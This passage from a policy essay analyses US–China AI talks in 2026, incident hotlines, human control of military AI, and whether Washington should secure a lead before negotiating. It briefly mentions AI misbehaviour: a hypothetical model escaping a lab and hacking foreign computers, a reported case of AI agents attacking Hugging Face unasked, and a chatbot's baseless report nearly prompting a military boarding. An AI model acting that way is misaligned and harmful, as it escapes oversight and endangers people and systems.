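The texts are so similar that officials must have drafted them together. Most of the differences are trivial, but the name used for AI might matter more. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text never uses that term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. Trump seems to mean AI in general, so this is probably just branding. But if a later American official read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense, very little that happens today would count as one.

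The visit produced only one of the five results the Center for American Progress had hoped for, an agreement to set up an emergency line. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### What counts as an incident?

Bessent has said that either government should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But as late as 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") reports that the two countries still disagree over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China does not want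 the United States to set the threshold alone.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?") is the fullest public account of what might come next. It proposes that the governments first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. It also proposes involving more countries in AI governance. These proposals would require more of both governments than anything in the September texts, but they come from a media account, which can propose deadlines and penalties more easily than a government can accept them.

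Two likely cases show why the threshold is hard to set. Criminals might download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack American hospitals. The developer may know nothing about the attack, and Beijing could reasonably say that China isn't responsible for reporting it. In theller second case, a model escapes from an American laboratory and starts breaking into Chinese computers. Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack, and Washington could prevent retaliation by quickly calling to say it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Washington would be more convincing if it called before the Chinese had noticed anything and explained how to stop the model, but the explanation might reveal how the laboratory's systems work.

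The hotline between Washington and Moscow began with a similar gap. The two governments set it up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, but it took them until 1971 to agree on a list of events that required a warning. Each promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised advance notice of some missile launches. The hotline was useful before the list existed because a president who wanted to talk could do so. An AI channel could be useful in the same way, but it would depend on officials choosing to report embarrassing failures to a rival.

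The channel might not have helped in the most alarming case reported so far. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in spring 2026, during the US–Iran conflict, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realised that the chatbot's report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

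Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York session. But Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks in May, and neither government has linked the two events. The Americans believed the report until the last moment, so they had no AI incident to warn Beijing about. If they had boarded the ship, the planned memorandum between the militaries would probably have been more useful.

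### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue at the next meeting to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would go beyond an exchange of views, but he did not say whether either side would share actual tests.

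Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. Trump again spoke against regulation. Xi repeated his call for human control and said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks.

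The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would rule out a drone that selects its own targets, while the second would allow it once a commander had approved the operation. Even the stricter version might not prevent an error like the one over the cargo ship, since humans were involved throughout and the boarding still nearly went ahead.

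China has not clearly confirmed the understanding. Xinhua's Korean-language report on the meeting includes Xi's general remarks about human control and Trump's interest in cooperating on "SI", but no agreement on military decisions. Xinhua may have chosen to omit an agreement, or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

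BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim deserves more caution, because Xinhua's report doesn't mention guardrails and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add any.

It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

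### How the results measure up

| Result | Binding | Checkable | Known change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of AI talks, November 2023 | No | Yes | One session, in Geneva |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | No | No | None |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | No | Yes, by whether meetings happen | One session, within trade talks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | Only in part | None |
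| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No | No | None |

The two governments can verify only each other's promises to talk. Each will know whether the other answers the incident channel, but not how many incidents the other chose not to report. There is no public evidence that the talks have led either government to delay a model, change a weapon or drop a restriction. Either government may have secretly changed its military procedures, but outsiders can't attribute such changes to the talks.

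The talks have also done little harm. There is no sign that they have revealed secrets or slowed either country's programme, probably because neither government has offered anything valuable. They have continued despite the disputes over distillation and chips, which has some value even if the talks don't resolve those disputes.

This record gives only limited support to the early-engagement argument, which predicts that agreement gets harder as the technology matures. The US–China talks have become somewhat more productive over time. The first session, in Geneva, produced nothing concrete. The dialogue and the incident channel came more than two years later, after AI models had broken into outside systems and Chinese companies had come close to the American frontier. Perhaps leaders become more willing to talk when they fear accidents or when a rival is harder to ignore.

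There are other explanations, however. Trump and Xi have both worked to improve relations, and their trade talks gave AI a place on an existing agenda. The argument for early talks also concerns limits on the technology, and neither government has seriously proposed any. Two official sessions in three years are too few to show whether sustained talks would produce such limits.

### Do small steps lead to bigger ones?

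Supporters of the talks can point to the Cold War, when the US–Soviet hotline came before the first limits on missiles. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other will find it easier to judge whether a warning is sincere. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly thought the September talks mattered because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

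The talks have also broadened. In Lima in 2024, the leaders talked about human control of nuclear weapons, and by Bessent's account they extended the idea to other military operations in 2026. But the newer understanding is weaker in that the two governments have not both published it, as they did the Lima one.

Sceptics can answer that small steps sometimes replace bigger ones, and that the talks make a race look safer without slowing it. In their view, a summit that produces a dialogue lets both presidents say they are dealing with AI while their companies carry on as before. Trump can point to the incident channel when someone asks for regulation, and Xi can call for human control without saying which Chinese models he would restrict. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

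The history of other US–China channels supports the sceptics more than the text of the agreements does. China cut off military contacts in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024, both times over Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way, just when the governments needed it. Treating AI as part of the trade talks also means that a quarrel about tariffs could end the dialogue.

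It is harder to show that the talks have replaced regulation or a treaty. Trump opposed regulation before they began, and neither government was offering a treaty. For now, the most likely harm is complacency. The argument that these steps will lead to further ones would look stronger if each government named an office to run the channel and the two published a list of reportable incidents. If the next few summits only announce the dialogue again, the sceptics will have the better argument.

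### Content and pace

The US–China talks that some people called for in 2023 have begun, at least formally. People now disagree about what the two governments should discuss and how fast they should move. Gilad Abiri writes in Caixin that they should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the companies into the talks and would probably require the kind of regulation Trump has rejected. Bessent's exchange of testing practices is a more modest way to start on the same problem.

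Some of the work may also happen below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly and that California could start building trust and a framework first. California can regulate many of the companies that build American frontier models, though as a state it can't sign a treaty with China.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the unfinished business includes tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the trade truce. The White House has not said that time will be set aside for AI. If the two presidents discuss it, they could agree on who answers the incident channel and what events would lead either side to use it. This would not require Trump to accept regulation or Xi to slow down a Chinese company.

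## Should the leader secure its advantage first or talk now?

Writers on both sides of today's dispute usually want rules that eventually cover China, and they disagree mostly about when to negotiate. Some think the United States should first build a lead so large that Beijing has little choice but to accept its terms. In 1945, Byrnes hoped the bomb would give the United States similar leverage over the Soviets, while Stimson warned that delaying talks would make them more suspicious.

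### Lead first, then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, he argues that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do decades of military research within a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

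He doubts any treaty could hold while the race is close. Governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months might be permanent, and each would be tempted to cheat by racing ahead in secret. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building some more gained little. Coe and Vaynman's model supports his view, because in it a deal needs much closer monitoring when a breach would be quick and decisive.

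Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to be about two years ahead, so that it could stop for six months at a dangerous stage without being overtaken. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

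Aschenbrenner says the United States took this path with nuclear weapons, but the precedent fits badly. Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, the American programme of help with civilian nuclear technology, in December 1953, more than four years after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union jointly sponsored the nonproliferation treaty that followed in 1968. The United States used its help and power to persuade many countries without the bomb not to acquire it, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union, its main rival, to give up its own.

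Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his plan for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it (the carrot). Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace. The coalition would win over more and more of the world until its worst adversaries were isolated and had reason to stop competing.

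In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei said that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making its systems safe. If the US and China were level, he argued, the Americans would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. He favored export controls because they widen the lead without anyone having to build faster. He was still arguing for them in June 2026, when, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for tighter chip controls and a coalition that shares supply chains while denying adversaries access to them.

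Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the month Trump went to Beijing, describes two futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, restricts the use of foreign data centres, deters distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The target lead of 12 to 24 months is roughly two to three times the average gap that Epoch AI has measured.

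Anthropic's confidence comes mostly from chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and a study estimating that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The study's estimate assumes that Washington tightens its controls, as Anthropic wants, so it is little guide to the present. The United States already had far more computing power than China in 2026, yet its models were only months ahead. Anthropic blames smuggling and distillation for this. If it is right, stopping them would widen the gap, but Chinese developers have also found ways to do more with fewer chips.

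Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, but says the prospects are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It argues partly that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. That is a plausible reason to expect more caution from the leader, but it doesn't show that the follower would become more cooperative. Anthropic gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative because it had fallen further behind. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology, accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China with unfounded confidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

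### What Amodei changed in late 2026

By September, Amodei was more worried about speed, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. This was because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

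In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the agreement to set up an incident channel. Anthropic's paper in May had focused mostly on getting further ahead and treated talks as something that would work better afterwards, whereas Amodei now recommends doing both at once.

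Amodei also gave up a little of his own company's lead. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His essay says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, but the American lead shrinks by that much only if Anthropic's American competitors slow down too.

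The delay may also matter less than it sounds, because research continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, modelled the delay and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

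Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope for might be enough. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, even the longest lead anyone has proposed would be too short, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

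Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. This would give up more at the outset than Stimson's offer, which depended on the Soviets stopping too.

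*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to people who fear that caution would let China take the lead. Amodei argues that Washington has other ways to hold China back, including three chip bills he supports, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But if the United States can already give up some of its lead for safety, Washington has less reason to wait for a lead of 12 to 24 months before it talks to Beijing.

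### Why the rival might not wait

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) consider a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in a desert compound. Chinese satellites would see the compound, and Beijing would then face two bad outcomes. The Americans might succeed and be able to dictate terms, or they might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger China as well.

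China would have ways to prevent both. It could secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no country seeks a monopoly because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They think the United States and China are already in this position.

Their historical examples don't quite fit the theory. They say that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the country with the bomb would have attacked a country trying to get it, whereas in the AI case the country that was behind would attack the leader. Stalin had no means of doing that in 1945, so the atomic monopoly can't show whether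 he would have done it if he could. He responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build a bomb, which suggests that a bid for dominance is at least as likely to make a rival speed up as to make it attack.

American companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. China's publicly known responses have been to build its own chips and to train models partly on American ones. Beijing may not believe the companies, or it may not think a lead of a few months is worth risking a war over. A longer lead would increase the danger of sabotage, so a plan to extend the lead to 24 months has to survive a period in which China can see the gap widening and can still act to stop it. Ferguson's fear that China might move against Taiwan is a version of this worry.

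Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", and he would offer China a deal partly to prevent a last desperate attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer only once an American victory was clear. The most dangerous period would come before that, when China could see that it was losing and still had time to change the result.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, however, supports early talks about thresholds and warnings much better than it supports early limits on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They prefer deterrence, which works only if each government knows what would provoke the other. They recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation and some transparency into data centres, and officials would have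 to talk to arrange either one.

Other critics question whether the race would produce a victory the United States could exploit. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts much of his analysis but argues that people may not be able to control the systems he describes, and that cooperation with China would serve American interests better. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says the plan for a dominant coalition of democracies would harm American security. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. The writers who want that lead say much more about how to get it than about how China would respond while the United States pursued it.

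### A promise made by the winner

Aschenbrenner's deal depends on an American promise not to interfere in China after winning. The United States would have good reason to make that promise before it won, but afterwards it might have reasons to break it, and China would no longer have the power to punish it for doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Chinese leaders can foresee it, so they would heavily discount the promise.

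Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing would rate the promised deal at 60, a broken promise at 10, and a risky attempt to sabotage the American project at 30. It would prefer the deal to sabotage only if it thought Washington was more than 40 per cent likely to keep its word. The more complete the American victory, the harder it would be to persuade Beijing of that. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. If so, it would also remove China's best protection against Washington breaking its promise.

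Amodei's plan makes the promise even harder to believe. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he also wanted to use AI to defeat censorship in authoritarian countries and so help make them democratic. The Chinese Communist Party would certainly regard that as interference. Stimson gave up a similar aim for Russia in 1945 because it would have made an agreement harder to reach. Washington's reversals on chip exports won't have built much trust either, and no president can bind the next one.

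A leader can partly remedy this by handing over something that it can't easily take back, such as chips or a working copy of a medical model. It can let the rival station inspectors in its data centres before the outcome is decided. It can involve other countries, which would have their own reasons to object if it broke its word. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes letting a body whose legitimacy extends beyond one coalition certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, with a UN process on verification before the next major leap in capability. That would be hard to set up in time, but China could trust it more than a promise from the White House.

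An early agreement has a commitment problem too, since either country could secretly break it. But two countries of similar strength can punish each other by going back to the race, a threat that no longer restrains a country that has already won. Fudan University noted the same need for mutual restraint in an earlier Anthropic discussion of a pause. That pause would have required leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

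### Four years of atomic monopoly

The American government tried something close to a lead-first policy after the war. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves told a Senate committee that the United States should keep making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed. He also wanted inspectors who could go anywhere in the world, including "into every man's house". Under this policy the country would keep its advantage until it could get nearly perfect terms.

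Securing the advantage first is attractive only if the advantage will last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says forecasts of how soon other countries would get the bomb were crucial in shaping American policy while the United States was the only country that had it. Most of those forecasts predicted dates that were much too late.

| Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Groves, 1945 | About 1965 |
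| Truman | Never |
| Intelligence analysts, 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Intelligence analysts, December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| An engineer in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid to late 1950s |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 |

According to War on the Rocks, Groves based his forecast on a low opinion of Soviet industry, which he did not think could give Soviet scientists the support they needed. He knew better than almost anyone how hard it had been to build the American plants, and this knowledge probably misled him. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), drawing on a history by Michael Gordin, adds that many forecasters underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could get. It names the Air Force as the only institution that got the date right.

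Further study did not improve American intelligence estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. According to the CIA's history of the episode, analysts began in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953, which was nearly right, but put more weight on 1953 each time they revisited the question over the next three years. In December 1947 they thought it almost certain that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951. Houghton calculates that the Soviets took half the time American intelligence had predicted. After the Soviet test, the CIA's director said the error was only "a few months", since analysts had considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date, but the National Security Archive reports that some members of Congress were not convinced.

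Americans can now measure China's models every month, so they are unlikely to be wrong by 16 years about where China stands. But Anthropic's target is a forecast about 2028 that depends on how well the government enforces its controls and how quickly Chinese engineers find ways around them. American leaders in 1945 had similar reasons to believe in their own advantage, though better forecasts, such as Bush and Conant's, were available.

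A correct forecast would not have made the bomb more useful in negotiations. In September 1945 Byrnes met the other foreign ministers in London to discuss the peace treaties. At a reception there, Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The Soviets conceded nothing important, and the conference broke up without agreement. By December Byrnes had given up on using the bomb as leverage. Over the next three years Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia.

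The blockade of Berlin is an even clearer case. In June 1948, when the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, Stalin cut the land routes to the western half of the city. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air for nearly eleven months until Stalin lifted the blockade. The bomb didn't deter him from starting the crisis, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

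People sometimes cite Iran as a counterexample. Soviet troops left the north of the country in the spring of 1946 after American protests, and Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. But no record of an ultimatum has turned up, and the Iranian government had promised the Soviets an oil concession at the time.

It is usually easier to deter a rival from doing something than to make it give something up. The American atomic monopoly may have deterred the Soviet Union, though Stalin doesn't seem to have been planning to attack Western Europe. Lead-first strategies depend on the harder task, because they expect China to accept limits it would otherwise refuse. The United States had a four-year lead, twice the longest lead Anthropic hopes for, and could not get the Soviet Union to accept its plan for international control.

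Someone who favours securing the lead first can reply that the bomb was not decisive. The Americans had few bombs at first and a much smaller army than the Soviets. A superintelligence that could disable an enemy's whole military would be a far stronger threat. This objection is serious, and it makes 1945–49 weak evidence about a lead as complete as the one Aschenbrenner imagines. The period is better evidence about the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's paper. That lead might leave China with weaker AI, but China would probably still have its nuclear weapons, factories and army.

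The Americans also never seriously threatened to use their advantage. Russell's biographers still argue about whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one to force Moscow to accept international control. A lead may produce an agreement if the leading country is willing to threaten war, but Truman was not. People who want the US to secure its lead in AI before negotiating rarely say what an American president should threaten if China refuses a deal.

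### A worked example

A simple calculation can show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a good agreement is worth 100 and a disaster 0. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose an offer made now has a 0.2 chance of success, and that if it fails the outcome is worth 35. The expected value is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 35 = 48

Now suppose the United States waits. It has a 0.5 chance of securing a decisive lead. If it does, it makes an offer that has a 0.4 chance of success, and if that fails the outcome is worth 40. The value of reaching a decisive lead is therefore

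0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64

If the United States never secures the lead, the outcome is worth 20. The expected value of waiting is

0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 20 = 42

Although a later offer made from strength is twice as likely to succeed, offering now is better because the decisive lead may never come. Waiting is better only if the chance of getting that lead is above about 0.64.

The other numbers matter as well. Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

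| Assumption | Value in the example | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of securing a decisive lead | 0.5 | Above 0.64 |
| Chance that an offer now succeeds | 0.2 | Below 0.11 |
| Outcome if an offer now fails | 35 | Below 27.5 |
| Chance that a later offer succeeds | 0.4 | Above 0.6 |
| Outcome with a decisive lead but no deal | 40 | Above 60 |
| Outcome if the lead never comes | 20 | Above 32 |

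Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", so he would put the chance that talks succeed now well below 0.11. On that assumption, he is right to wait. He and Anthropic would probably also value an American lead without a deal more highly. If that lead is worth 80 instead of 40, waiting is worth 54 and is clearly better than talking now. Someone who expects a decisive lead to end in loss of control would value the lead much less.

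The commitment problem and the danger of sabotage both count against waiting. Without them, waiting is better only when the chance of a decisive lead is above 0.64. If China doubts the winner's promises and the chance that a later offer succeeds falls to 0.2, that threshold rises to about 0.88. If instead pursuing a lead carries a 10 per cent risk of a disastrous war, the threshold rises to about 0.76.

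The example is too simple in one important way. It treats an offer now and the pursuit of a lead as alternatives, although a failed offer need not end the pursuit. Suppose the United States makes its offer, fails, and then goes on building its lead with the same 0.5 chance as before. The expected value is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 42 = 53.6

That is better than either choice alone. Even if the failed offer took some time and cut the chance of a decisive lead to 0.4, the result would be about 50. The chance would have to fall to about 0.17 for waiting in silence to be as good. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if an offer now is unlikely to succeed and making it would greatly reduce the chance of a decisive lead.

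### Talking while staying ahead

How much of its lead the United States risks by attempting talks depends on what it offers. A conversation like Bohr's would risk little, so it is worth trying soon even if it will probably fail, while a halt like Stimson's could use up much of a lead of several months. Lifland's pause carries a risk similar to that of Stimson's halt, but Lifland would accept it, believing that the lead is too short to make anyone safe.

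In 2026 the American government was already holding talks with China while trying to stay ahead of it, and its new chip rules did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. The meeting shows that China will talk to a country that is trying to hold it back, but not that it would accept limits from that country.

Some ways of staying ahead are also easier to combine with talks than others. In July 1946, weeks after Baruch presented his plan, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on ships. The tests made it easier for Moscow to dismiss the plan as a cover for American power. A secret government project to build superintelligence would hurt talks with China in a similar way if Beijing discovered it. Better protection for model weights is easier to combine with talks, because it threatens nobody and China would want the same protection against criminals.

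A government that intends to lead first and talk later also needs a way to decide when to start talking. Anthropic says that the competition with China has no finish line, and Aschenbrenner would wait until victory is clear, though his own argument suggests that may be too late. A president with a six-month lead can always put off talks in the hope of a nine-month lead next year. If Washington chooses to wait, it could at least decide in advance what it will offer and the date or measured lead at which it will make the offer.
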